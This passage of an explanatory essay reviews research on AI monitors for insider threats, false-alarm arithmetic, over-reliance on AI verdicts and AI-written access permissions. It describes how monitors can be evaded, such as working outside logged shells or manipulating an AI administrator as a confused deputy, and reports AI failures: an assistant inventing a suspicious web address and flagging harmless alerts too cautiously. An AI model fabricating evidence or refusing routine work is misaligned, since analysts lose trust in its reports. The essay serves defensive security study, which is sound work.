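| Monday 18:40 | File server | Reyes copies 60 design files to her laptop | She plans to work from home |
| Tuesday 19:05 | Shared drive | Reyes saves a compressed archive of 412 MB | She is backing up her work |
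| Wednesday 14:10 | Phone system | Reyes calls Cole for six minutes | They are colleagues |
| Wednesday 14:27 | Login service | Cole's account logs in from a new computer on a home connection | He has bought a laptop |
| Wednesday 14:41 | Web gateway | Cole's account uploads a file of 412 MB to personal cloud storage | He is sending files to a supplier |

Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but together the entries suggest that Reyes collected the files, rang Cole pretending to be from the IT department, got him to read out a login code and used his account to send the archive out of the company. The main clues are the identical file sizes and the 17 minutes between the call and the login.

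A model that reads one entry at a time misses both clues. If it reads one day at a time, it can't connect Wednesday's upload to Monday's copying. Reading one employee's records at a time could be worse than missing the theft, because the upload is under Cole's name and he would get the blame. But a large company's logs are far too long for a model to read at once, so every method has to split or summarise them.

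### Looking for unusual days

A language model can look for anomalies in everything an employee did, not just in counts such as the number of documents opened in a day. In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) wrote out each employee's day as text and fine-tuned a model (gave it further training) on the days of employees with no recorded misuse. The model then predicts each piece of a new day's text from the pieces before it. The day's score is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A piece with a probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% contributes 4.6, so a day with many improbable pieces gets a high score.

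Angdembay tested this on CERT, a set of simulated company logs. The text for each day described what an employee did and included facts about them, such as personality scores. When both counted towards the score, an insider's day of misuse scored higher than one of the same person's normal days about 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Counting only the actions raised this to 85%. So part of the original score reflected who someone was, which is a poor reason to investigate them. The usual way of testing detectors hides this problem, because more than 99% of its comparisons are between different people's days.

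Comparing employees with their colleagues can help too. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system that compares each access with the employee's role, team, projects and meetings, and with the people who usually open the same file. If an engineer opens a budget spreadsheet that nobody she works with ever opens, the system gives that access a high anomaly score. The system isn't a language model. Like other kinds of anomaly detection, it may miss someone who steals the files his own job requires, as Ding did, because opening them is normal for him.

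### Training a model on examples of theft

Anomaly detection needs no examples of theft, but a company that has some can train a model to recognise them. In *DMFI*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one pair of language models to read the text of emails and web pages, and another pair to read a short summary of what the employee did, when, on which computer and with which file or site. Within each pair, one model learned from normal examples and the other from malicious ones. The difference between their scores shows which kind of example a new day's activity resembles more, and a small neural network combines the results from the two pairs.

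In one example, an employee logged in at 1:34 a.m., connected an external device and visited WikiLeaks. The text models scored the WikiLeaks page 0.83 out of 1 and three Amazon pages 0.21 or less. The summary of the session scored 0.93, and the combined score was 0.91, which counted as an alarm.

On two versions of CERT, DMFI caught 92.9% and 93.8% of the malicious days and wrongly flagged 0.9% and 1.1% of the harmless ones. Kong and colleagues had removed most of the harmless days, so about one day in five was malicious. A processed version of the same data in *Anomaly Detection for Scenario-based Insider Activities using CGAN Augmented Data* (2021) has 966 malicious entries and 330,452 harmless ones. At that ratio, DMFI's rates would give a precision of about 23% instead of the reported 95%.

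### Asking a model that has had no training for the job

Few companies have many recorded thefts to learn from, so other researchers give a general-purpose model the logs and some instructions. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (Gelman, Hastings and Kenley, 2025) tested this on 385 system-log messages generated by Claude Sonnet 3.7, including four threats. Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o each searched the messages three times and caught all four threats every time. Sonnet wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless messages and GPT-4o about 45%.

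Four threats are too few to establish a detection rate. A model that misses half of all threats would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. Sonnet may also have had an advantage because it generated the messages. More importantly, the messages didn't form sequences, and one of the threats was a suspicious command with an unapproved program, so the test was closer to checking commands than to finding Reyes.

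Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, did use sequences. They cut each employee's history into overlapping windows of ten events. One model reads a window and gives it 17 scores between 0 and 1, for risks such as use of removable drives, work outside normal hours and access to sensitive files. Another model reads the scores for successive windows in order, without seeing the logs, and decides which windows are malicious. They split the work so that no single model has to interpret raw records and judge a person in the same step.

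The best version caught 94.5% of the malicious windows in a sample from CERT, but it also flagged roughly 86% of the harmless ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was only 48.6%, in a sample where 46.1% of the windows were malicious. The versions were ranked by F1, which is high only when precision and detection rate are both high. The best version did better than chance but was far from useful, since its F1 was 64.1% and a monitor that flagged every window would have scored 63.1%.

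Information about the employee's past hardly changed precision. When the researchers used the larger of their two models for both steps and gave it similar windows from the same person's history, false alarms fell from 4,490 to 3,447 out of 5,161 harmless windows, but the detection rate also fell, from about 90% to 73%. Both models were small enough for the researchers to run themselves, and a stronger model might make better use of the history.

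### Dividing the work among several models

Another approach is to divide the investigation among several models. GABM, an earlier system that Alghamdi and colleagues used for comparison, assigns a model to each type of log and has a supervisor model combine their findings. In its published results on CERT, it caught all the malicious activity, but only 36% of its alarms were correct.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on records from a simulated 51 days at a company. Ordinary software decided what happened, and language models wrote only the wording of messages, so the records couldn't contradict each other. Of the 2,904 records, 106 showed misconduct by three employees. Jax was stealing data, Tasha was disgruntled and looked through other departments' work, and Jordan carelessly left a password in some code. Each model worked in stages. It first read seven days of records at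 a time and picked out anyone with at least two suspicious signs, then investigated each of those people using their full history.

All ten models caught Jax and Tasha, but eight also named Chris, a colleague whose account Jax had got into after a phone call, much as Reyes got into Cole's. Every model connected the call with the login. Only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 cleared Chris, because the suspicious login came from a type of device he didn't use, while he was working normally on his own device. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited his normal logins but still named him as a suspect.

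Flynt also ran the models on records from before the misconduct began. Most models wrongly flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. That model had also caught both insiders, so a detection rate is of little use without a false-alarm rate.

This is the most relevant of the four studies to a case like Reyes's, but it is very small. The main results cover only two insiders, and some of the records contained labels that gave connections a real investigator would have to discover. For example, the record of Jax moving an archive gave the day the copying began, and the login to Chris's account had a note that a phone call had come first.

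The main results leave out Jordan, because one password in one piece of code never counts as two suspicious signs. Requiring more evidence does reduce false alarms. In a different simulation, Kausar, Muallem and colleagues (*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*, 2026) cut them from 33.7 per run to 0.2 by requiring several kinds of evidence before confirming a threat, although confirmation took longer. A company that requires more than one sign needs a separate check for single serious events, like the one Flynt's system has for exposed passwords.

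### Why nobody can rank the scores

| Study | Data | What the monitor judges | Malicious share | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Two versions of CERT | One employee's day | About 20% | 92.9% and 93.8% | 0.9% and 1.1% |
| Gelman and colleagues | 385 generated messages | One message | 1% | 4 of 4 | 10% and 45% |
| Flynt | 51 simulated days | One employee | 2 insiders, 48 innocent employees | 2 of 2 | 2% to 81% |
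| Alghamdi and colleagues | CERT, insiders' records only | Ten consecutive events | 46% | 94.5% | About 86% |

The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable because they count different things. Suppose a thief copies files on ten days and a monitor flags one of those days. Its detection rate is 10% if the researchers count days and 100% if they count people. Counting people also raises the false alarm rate. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of innocent employees' working days would flag about 92% of those employees at least once in a 250-day working year, assuming its mistakes were independent.

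The studies also use different harmless records. Alghamdi and colleagues took theirs from the insiders' own records just before and after an attack, and included no innocent employees. Flynt's false-alarm rates come from a period when nobody had done anything wrong. Alghamdi and colleagues claimed an F1 improvement of 11.4 percentage points over GABM, but conceded that the two could not be compared like for like, because GABM classifies individual log entries and its published description doesn't explain how its makers chose the harmless ones.

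A fair comparison tests every method on the same records and scores it in the same unit. Kong and colleagues came closest, by testing DMFI against 11 other methods on CERT. Audit-LLM, which divides the work among several models, came second on the older version of the data, with a detection rate of 91.6% and a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. XGBoost, a standard technique that uses no language model, had rates of 76% and 6.1%. This is some evidence that language models help, although the researchers ran the comparison themselves and their own system, DMFI, came first.

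### The simulated company behind much of the research

CERT is named after a division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also keeps a database of more than 1,000 real insider cases. Researchers rely on CERT's simulated logs because no comprehensive set of real ones is public, according to the survey *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020).

Version r4.2 of the dataset covers 1,000 imaginary employees from January 2010 to May 2011, with about 32 million records and 70 insiders. Version r5.2 has 2,000 employees, nearly 80 million records and 99 insiders. *Hybrid Deep Learning Model using SPCAGAN Augmentation for Insider Threat Analysis* (2022) describes logs of logins, emails, websites, files and removable drives, and insiders who follow a few set scenarios of data theft and sabotage. *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in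 Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (2017) reports that experts inserted the malicious events by hand in a later version.

The most serious problem with CERT is that a program generated its harmless activity at random from fixed probabilities. Kantchelian and colleagues observed that people at a large company are far more varied and unpredictable. Real engineers change projects, cover for sick colleagues or work all night before a deadline. A detector that raises few false alarms on CERT may therefore raise many more at a real company.

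The text is artificial too. The WikiLeaks page that DMFI flagged consisted of words such as "spy bait bait distort evade". Text like this gives a language model little chance to use its main advantage over older methods, which is understanding what people write.

CERT also lacks many records that would matter in Reyes's case, including logs from the separate login services that companies now use, chat messages and cases of one employee tricking another. Its labels also contain errors, and Angdembay had to correct the calendars that mark the days of misuse before using them. Flynt cites results from another simulation, Chimera, on which existing detectors had an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.99 on CERT. Near-maximum scores on CERT are probably due more to the dataset than to the quality of the detectors.

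### What a simulated insider can show

A great advantage of simulations is that the researchers know who is guilty. In a real company's logs, a theft that nobody noticed looks like harmless activity, so a monitor that caught it would appear to have made a mistake. Simulations are also good at exposing failures. If a model flags 39 of 48 innocent people in a simulated company, there is little reason to try it in a real one, where the logs are messier. Flynt's finding about Chris is useful for the same reason, because companies can now test whether their own monitors blame people whose accounts were stolen.

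Success in a simulation is much weaker evidence. Simulated insiders do what the simulation's designers thought of, and the people who build a detector often know what that is. For instance, Alghamdi and colleagues chose their 17 risks to cover the scenarios in CERT's documentation. A real thief may do something that isn't in anyone's scenario, and one who knows about the monitoring can spread the theft over months or imitate a colleague's habits.

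Google tested Facade by mixing simulated attacks into real logs and reported a false-alarm rate below 0.01%. This is far more convincing than a similar figure from CERT because the harmless activity was real. However, colleagues played the attackers, so only real use can show how well such systems perform against a company's actual insiders.

### Records that don't exist

All of these tests depend on the evidence being in the logs. The practitioner who doubted Shlegeris's proposal in the comments on *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier* gave examples of how evidence can be missing. Software that records what happens on each computer has to leave things out, because recording every file that every program opens could slow the machine down and fill the database. If a company records only what its engineers type into bash, the usual shell, an engineer can avoid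 being recorded by working in IPython, a tool for running Python code.

A better model can't make up for missing records, and an incomplete log can mislead it. If the company in the example didn't log phone calls, the remaining entries would point more strongly to Cole. Missing records also make apparent inactivity hard to interpret. One of Flynt's warning signs is a login with no activity after it, since people who log in normally go on to read email or open a document. But if the company doesn't record those activities, every login will show this warning sign.

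The records a company needs depend on which attacks it wants to catch. Kausar and colleagues matched kinds of attack with the records that reveal them. Bulk theft shows up mainly in file access and large downloads, while an employee taking over an administrator's powers shows up in permission changes and unusual administrative actions. To catch Reyes, the company would need records of file access, laptop activity, phone calls, logins with the device and location, and transfers to outside services. The clocks on all these systems would have to agree, and the company would need to know which person each account and device belonged to. It would also need information about people's work, such as their roles, projects and meetings, which Facade uses.

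Few companies could afford to record all of this for every system. They could start with the systems that hold whatever would be worst to lose, such as the model weights at an AI company. They would also have to protect the logs from the administrators whose actions they record, and keep them for a long time. If Google had deleted its logs after a year, it could not have found Ding's first upload.

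## How many false alarms would there be, and who would review them?

More complete logs would let a monitoring AI detect more attacks, but they would also contain many more harmless actions that it could mistake for attacks. Even an accurate monitor can raise more false alarms than a security team can review.

### Why most alarms would be false

At a hypothetical company, engineers run one million commands a day, ten of them malicious. The company's monitoring AI catches 96% of the malicious commands and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, roughly as the better models did in Bergman's test of aegish. On an average day, it would raise 9.6 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct. If each engineer runs 200 commands a day, the AI would flag each innocent engineer about twice a day on average.

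The general formula is:

precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the share of all commands that are malicious, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate. Statisticians call *b* the base rate, and overlooking it is the base-rate fallacy. In the example *b* is 0.00001, so *b* × *d* is about 0.00001 while (1 − *b*) × *f* is about 0.01, a thousand times larger. Raising the detection rate to 100% would hardly change the precision. Precision is one half when the two terms are equal, which requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000.

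| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 49% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that looks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day that each left traces in ten records. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, software that caught every intrusion could raise only one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records. At the same false-alarm rate, cutting the detection rate to 70% lowered the share of real alarms only to 58%, so Axelsson concluded that false alarms were the limiting factor for such software.

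He acknowledged that he had guessed the number of intrusions. He also had no measurements to support his belief that a security officer would soon learn to ignore alarms that were mostly false, although he noted that intruders were already advised to get past electronic alarms in the daytime, when guards are used to false ones. The arithmetic is valid whatever the guesses, and the base rate for insiders is probably lower than in his example, because a company with ten malicious commands every day would be under constant attack from its own staff. With one a day, precision would fall to about 0.01%.

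A theft usually takes several steps, and catching one of them may be enough. Suppose a theft takes ten commands, and the company sets its monitor to raise so few alarms that it catches only 30% of malicious commands. If the misses were independent, the monitor would still flag at least one of the ten about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), so the company could accept many more missed commands in exchange for fewer false alarms. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because a thief who has found a method that the monitor overlooks can use it for all ten commands.

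### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose instead that a second AI with the same error rates reviews every alarm. If the two make their mistakes independently, the second clears 99% of the false alarms, leaving about 100 a day. It also confirms 96% of the real ones, so precision rises to about 8% and the combined detection rate falls to 92%. A third independent AI would leave about one false alarm a day and raise precision to around 90%.

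These gains depend almost entirely on the two AIs making independent errors. If the second AI repeats just one in ten of the first one's false alarms, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only about 1% of alerts are correct.

Models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes about what counts as an attack, and there is evidence of shared errors in other subjects. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. Among human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that both get a question wrong often choose the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall. If a company chooses a more accurate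 second model, its errors may therefore be less independent of the first model's.

Letting many models vote doesn't reliably solve this either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote did worse even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of them.

None of these studies tested security alarms. A more direct reason to expect shared mistakes in security is that the reviewers may lack the same information. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 members of security teams at 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One manager said that a language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. A second model with the same logs would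 probably have agreed with the first unless it also had the backup schedule.

### How an AI could investigate an alarm

An AI that investigates alarms, the fourth use Shlegeris proposed in *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, could look for that kind of information.

Suppose an account sends 300 gigabytes to an unfamiliar server at 2 a.m. The AI first collects the surrounding logs to find out which program sent the data, who started it and whether the same thing happened on earlier nights. It then reads the program's code, which compresses a database and copies it to an address in a settings file. This suggests a nightly backup, but a thief could easily hide a theft inside a backup, so the AI checks further. If the job is on the backup schedule, the address belongs to the company's storage supplier and the file is about as large as yesterday's, the AI closes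 the alarm and records its reasons. If someone changed the address last week without approval, the AI passes the alarm and the evidence to a person.

AI models have been poor at investigating alerts when left to organise the work themselves. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from a replay of four days of recorded activity on a network under attack. Of these alerts, 225 were related to the attack. The model could search the logs before dismissing each alert or passing it on. The paper compared five common ways of organising the investigation. The simplest, a few searches followed by a decision, did best. It missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst missed 70.2%.

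One reason was that the model treated an empty search result as a sign that the alert was harmless. When its searches found no records, four of the five methods dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may mean only that the model searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine. Asking the model to review its own decision made things worse. In one version, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 right ones to wrong, mostly without finding any new records.

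Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several copies of the model. One copy plans the investigation and reaches a verdict. Another challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's private reasoning, and a third acts as judge. The judge requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on, and can order more searches. This system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and wrongly passed on about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. So copies of a single model can usefully check each other, at least when they reason separately and can look for new evidence.

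The result probably overstates how well the system works, though. The researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts they later used to test it. Those alerts were also easy to tell apart, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about failed web requests, and no harmless alert in the sample came from either rule. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, which is better than the AI system did. The attacks were also mostly scans of a web server for weaknesses, which look very little like an engineer copying files she is allowed to open.

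### What happened in a working security team

The best independent evidence from real work is *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026). Two of the researchers worked for about 14 months as analysts in a large university's security team, where most analysts are students. They built an AI assistant that looks up whether an outside address is known to be malicious, finds the university computer that contacted it, identifies the computer's owner and drafts a report. The assistant can read records but not change anything, and a person makes the final decision.

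Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts between late April and the end of July 2026. The three who used it most said it saved them time, and the researchers put the saving at 30–50%. This figure is rough because the researchers had only the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without AI. One analyst estimated that a usual alert took 15 minutes by hand, and closed alerts with the assistant in a median of 7.6 minutes. Another took a median of 20.6 minutes with the assistant, which was longer than their 8-minute estimate for a routine alert but within their estimate for a complex one.

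Analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text on 91% of the alerts but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. In most of the disagreements, the assistant was more cautious than the analysts. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Using it would look odd in many offices, but the analysts knew that students at the university do so all the time, which the assistant had no way to look up.

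The assistant also made plainer mistakes. Once it reported that a computer was infected because the alert linked to a description of malware. Another time it invented a suspicious web address, which the analyst discovered only by asking where the address came from. Nobody independently checked the alerts that the analysts closed, so the study can't show how many attacks they and the assistant missed.

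A saving of this size wouldn't be enough for the company in the example. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 false alarms a day would take 2,500 hours to review, or more than 300 people working full time. Halving the time would still leave work for more than 150. The company needs an AI that closes nearly all the alarms without a person. That is a much bigger step than letting it draft reports, and security teams seem to have been slow to take it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes a ten-month study of 45 analysts with access to GPT-4, who used it most often to understand commands, and next most often to write and edit text.

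Microsoft has tested the bigger step on emails that employees had reported as possible phishing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) randomly divided 167 outside security analysts into groups with and without help from the company's AI agent. With help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. But 83% of that gain came from removing the emails the AI had judged harmless, so that nobody had to read them. The 6.5 figure also came from a sample on which the AI had made no mistakes. If 20% of the emails were malicious and the AI's precision and detection rate were both 80%, the gain fell to about three times. Microsoft sells the agent, so its productivity figures should be treated with some caution. Phishing reports are also a much easier case than employees' commands, because about 12% of the emails in the sample were malicious.

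### When reviewers trust the AI too much

Bono's most useful result, which is less favourable to the product, is that analysts checked the AI's alarms but tended to accept its all-clears. The researchers planted mistakes by labelling some malicious emails as harmless. Analysts who saw the AI's wrong verdict missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. The two groups did about equally well when the AI wrongly called a harmless email malicious. Accepting the all-clears was partly reasonable, since the researchers had told the analysts that 95% of them were correct.

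Bono concluded that people should stop reviewing emails the AI has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. This saves a lot of time, but analysts who saw wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the planted emails, and a company that followed this advice would catch none of them.

AI advice can mislead less experienced people too, although they may also have more to gain from it. Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, asked 24 people with computing backgrounds, none of them professional analysts, to look for intrusions in network records. They found 59% of the intrusions alone and 75% with help from GPT-4. Following the AI's advice, they corrected 14 wrong answers and abandoned five right ones. Everyone worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, and each person judged only four samples. In the same researchers' phishing test, people followed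 the AI's advice more often when it sounded confident.

Thurner and colleagues interviewed practitioners, who rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks from language models. A security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." The practitioners blamed time pressure, fatigue and a weaker sense of personal responsibility when an AI shares the decision. One manager said that when the AI's answers keep turning out to be right, people skip a review because that is easier, and then skip it again.

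Most interviewees wanted AI to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, because a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary investigation. But across a million commands a day, the extra false alarms could tire reviewers until they stop checking and miss attacks anyway. They would also put more innocent employees under suspicion.

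Making the AI's evidence easier to check seems to help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Analysts in the university team hardly used their assistant until it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had looked up, which the language model couldn't have invented. Reviewers can also make their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but reviewers then have to do much of the work the AI was supposed to save them.

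A company also has to find out whether its reviewers, human or AI, are missing attacks, and spot checks would hardly help. In the example, the monitor clears about 990,000 commands a day, of which 0.4 on average are malicious. Someone who reread 1,000 cleared commands every day would find a missed attack about once every seven years. The company could get an answer within weeks by planting fake attacks, as Bono did with emails, but only for the kinds of attack it thought to plant.

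## Can AI reduce employees' access instead of watching how they use it?

If employees have less access, a company will have fewer actions to check. An employee who can't open a database can't copy it, so there are no alarms about his use of it to review. But employees need access to do their jobs. Two of Shlegeris's proposals, trust displacement and AI-written permissions, are meant to reduce that access without stopping the work.

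### Asking for a task instead of typing commands

Suppose an engineer has to delete old log files from a server. At most companies she would log in as an administrator and run a script. With trust displacement, she would ask an AI administrator to "delete the logs older than 30 days on server 12". The AI would write the commands, run them and report the result, so she would no longer need an administrator's login.

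In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, Shlegeris argued that having an AI write commands from employees' requests is safer than monitoring the commands employees write themselves, because an insider may be able to craft a command whose harm a monitor doesn't notice. For example, one line of a 40-line clean-up script could make a folder of passwords readable to every account on the server. If the insider can send only a request in English, the AI writes the script, and that line won't be there unless he gets the AI to include it.

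He can still ask for something that sounds reasonable. "Copy the customer database to the test server so that I can reproduce a bug" is an ordinary request, but it could also let him steal the database if the test server is badly protected. So the AI still has to judge people's intentions, although a colleague can check one English sentence much faster than 40 lines of code. Trust displacement does little to protect information that employees have to read themselves, such as the documents Ding copied.

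### The fixed tools that companies already use

Google reduced its employees' access before language models could do this work. At first it recorded the commands that engineers typed on live machines and searched them for malicious behaviour. It has since taken away most employees' ability to type commands on those machines, because detection is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion", as Google wrote in a 2024 description of its controls.

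Most of them now work through safe proxies, programs that run a predefined set of commands on an engineer's behalf. An engineer can see how much memory a service uses without asking anyone, but needs a colleague's approval to delete data. Someone who needs more can request temporary access, usually for less than a day. A few teams that debug low-level infrastructure can still type commands directly if a colleague approves. Google also keeps emergency keys offline in case it locks itself out.

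*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) gives two reasons for this policy. An engineer might shut down the wrong group of machines because of a typo, or a malicious engineer might shut down a group on purpose. In a case study of the same tools, Google estimated that the policy could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages it evaluated.

The weakness of fixed tools is that someone has to foresee what engineers will need. One of Shlegeris's commenters, who had managed permissions, said this requires engineers with long experience of the system, so companies do it only for especially sensitive or dangerous actions.

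AI could make such tools much less work to build. It could read a year of restart commands and write a small program that restarts one chosen server and does nothing else. An engineer would then review the program. Or AI could act as an administrator and handle the requests that no tool covers. An AI administrator could deal with problems that nobody foresaw, but it is less safe than the small program because someone could persuade it to do a different job.

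### A backup script with fewer permissions

Programs have permissions too, and an insider can exploit them. Suppose a script copies a customer database to a backup server every night and runs with full administrator rights. Anyone who can edit the script can then do anything on the machine that runs it, even though the script only needs to read the database and write to the backup server.

| Resource | With full administrator rights | With a short list of permissions |
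|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Read, change and delete | Read |
| The script's settings file | Read, change and delete | Read |
| Folder for finished backups | Read, change and delete | Add new files |
| All other files, including passwords and payroll | Read, change and delete | No access |
| Network | Connect to any address | Connect to the backup server |

An AI could draft this list and correct it after test runs, for example by adding permission for the one folder where the script has to create a temporary file. Once the list is enforced, if an employee edits the script to send the database to his own server, the connection will fail.

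Test runs show only what the script did on those days. If it also copies an archive on the first of each month, the new list will break the first monthly backup. It would be worse if an insider had already added a line that copies the payroll, because an AI that allows whatever the system blocked would authorise the theft. The AI therefore has to account for what the script is meant to do.

### Why people avoid this work

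Linux computers have had tools for such lists for more than 20 years. SELinux labels every file and program, and its rules use those labels to specify which files each program may use. Red Hat's *Getting started with SELinux* gives the example of an attacker who takes over a file-sharing program but still can't reach a database's files on the same machine. AppArmor, which is simpler, lists the files each program may use by their location, and has a learning mode that drafts the list from what the program tried to do.

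SELinux and AppArmor are hard to configure because the programs they restrict are complicated. In *Empowering End Users to Confine Their Own Applications*, Schreuders, McGill and Payne (2011) had 39 people, many of them information technology students, restrict two programs with each system. Participants generally found AppArmor easier than SELinux, according to InternetNews' *AppArmor more user friendly than SELinux?*. But they had far more success with a third system, which the researchers had designed. Its users choose what a program is for, such as web browsing, and the software fills in most of the details.

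Even experienced developers find it hard to restrict a program's access. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, watched seven of them restrict one application with Seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the operating system. They struggled to work out which requests each part of the program made, and all seven reached different solutions. An AI that can read the whole program quickly should be good at identifying those requests. But when experienced developers reach different solutions, a company can't easily check whether an AI has found the right one.

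SELinux is the default on Android and Red Hat's version of Linux, according to Linux Journal's *Securing Linux*, so Shlegeris exaggerated when he wrote that almost nobody outside the military uses it. In February 2025 another version of Linux, openSUSE Tumbleweed, replaced AppArmor with SELinux on new installations (openSUSE, *Tumbleweed Adopts SELinux as Default*, 2025). Most of these users never write a rule, because the rules come with the system. In 2011 those ready-made rules mainly restricted system services, and did not restrict most of the programs people started themselves. Shlegeris's point therefore applies better to a company's own scripts, for which no supplier has written rules.

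### How often AI-written permissions are wrong

Recent tests have mostly measured how well AI writes access policies, the rules for who may do what in an application or cloud service. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4 lists of requests that a policy on Amazon's cloud should allow or deny. The policies it wrote handled 83.8% of the requests correctly. When GPT-4 worked from a loose description in English, most of its policies wrongly allowed some requests and wrongly blocked others. More precise descriptions produced better policies, but writing them is part of the work a company would use AI to avoid.

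In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), Apple researchers Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested how well a model could translate 372 written rules into access control policies. When the model translated each rule in one step, 15.3% of the policies were fully correct. When the researchers split the work into stages and added automatic checks, 50.3% were. A policy counted as correct only if it also passed a style check, so not every failure was a security hole, but many were. The one-step method mistranslated 62.5% of the rules that prohibited something, and the staged method mistranslated 12.5%. A typical error is to turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse.

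The most realistic test is in *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where models wrote policies for 228 real software projects from the code, comments and documentation. After automatic repairs, the official checking tool accepted at least 99% of the policies. Policies written in the language OpenFGA gave the expected answer to 98–99.6% of test requests, compared with 82–86.5% for those in Cedar and 76–80% for those in Rego. Many decisions in Cedar and Rego depended on six or more conditions at once, while most of those in OpenFGA depended on one or none.

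Other models had worked out the expected answers from the same evidence, and people who reviewed a sample of the test cases found 3–9% of them faulty. Some disagreements may therefore come from mistakes in the tests, and the models may sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer.

Between 41% and 56% of the policies that the projects' own developers wrote also failed the same tools' checks, although some may have failed only because the tool lacked a library they depended on. The AI took about five minutes and cost between $0.55 and $1.57 per project, so a company could afford to have it draft permissions for every script it owns.

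Whether an AI's errors make access rules too strict or too broad matters more than how many errors it makes. Someone will complain the first time an overly strict rule stops them working, but an overly broad one can go unnoticed for years. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the example of an AI that should let developers read everything in "project-data" but lets them read everything whose name starts with "project-". If the company has a folder called "project-salaries", developers can read it, and none of them has a reason to report the error. A company that corrects only the errors people complain about will therefore end up with permissions that are too broad.

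Organisations can check for overly broad access rules before anyone uses them. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a second check by a language model found 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had planted in access rules. *Generation, Not Selection* (2026) had a model propose rules from access logs, then tested them on requests that should be denied. The rules wrongly allowed at most 0.8% of these requests, but in the worst run the model recovered only five of the nine correct rules. Granting too few permissions would annoy employees, but it is safer than granting too many.

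### The confused deputy

An AI administrator would hold the powers that the company had taken from everyone else. Even if it had no aims of its own, an employee might be able to get it to use those powers for him. Programmers call this the confused-deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Hardy.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells Hardy's story. A compiler, a program that turns source code into software, had permission to write its statistics in a protected folder that also contained the billing file. A user asked the compiler to save some output and named the billing file as the destination, so the compiler overwrote the billing file. The user didn't have permission to do this, but the compiler did, and it didn't check whose permission it should be using.

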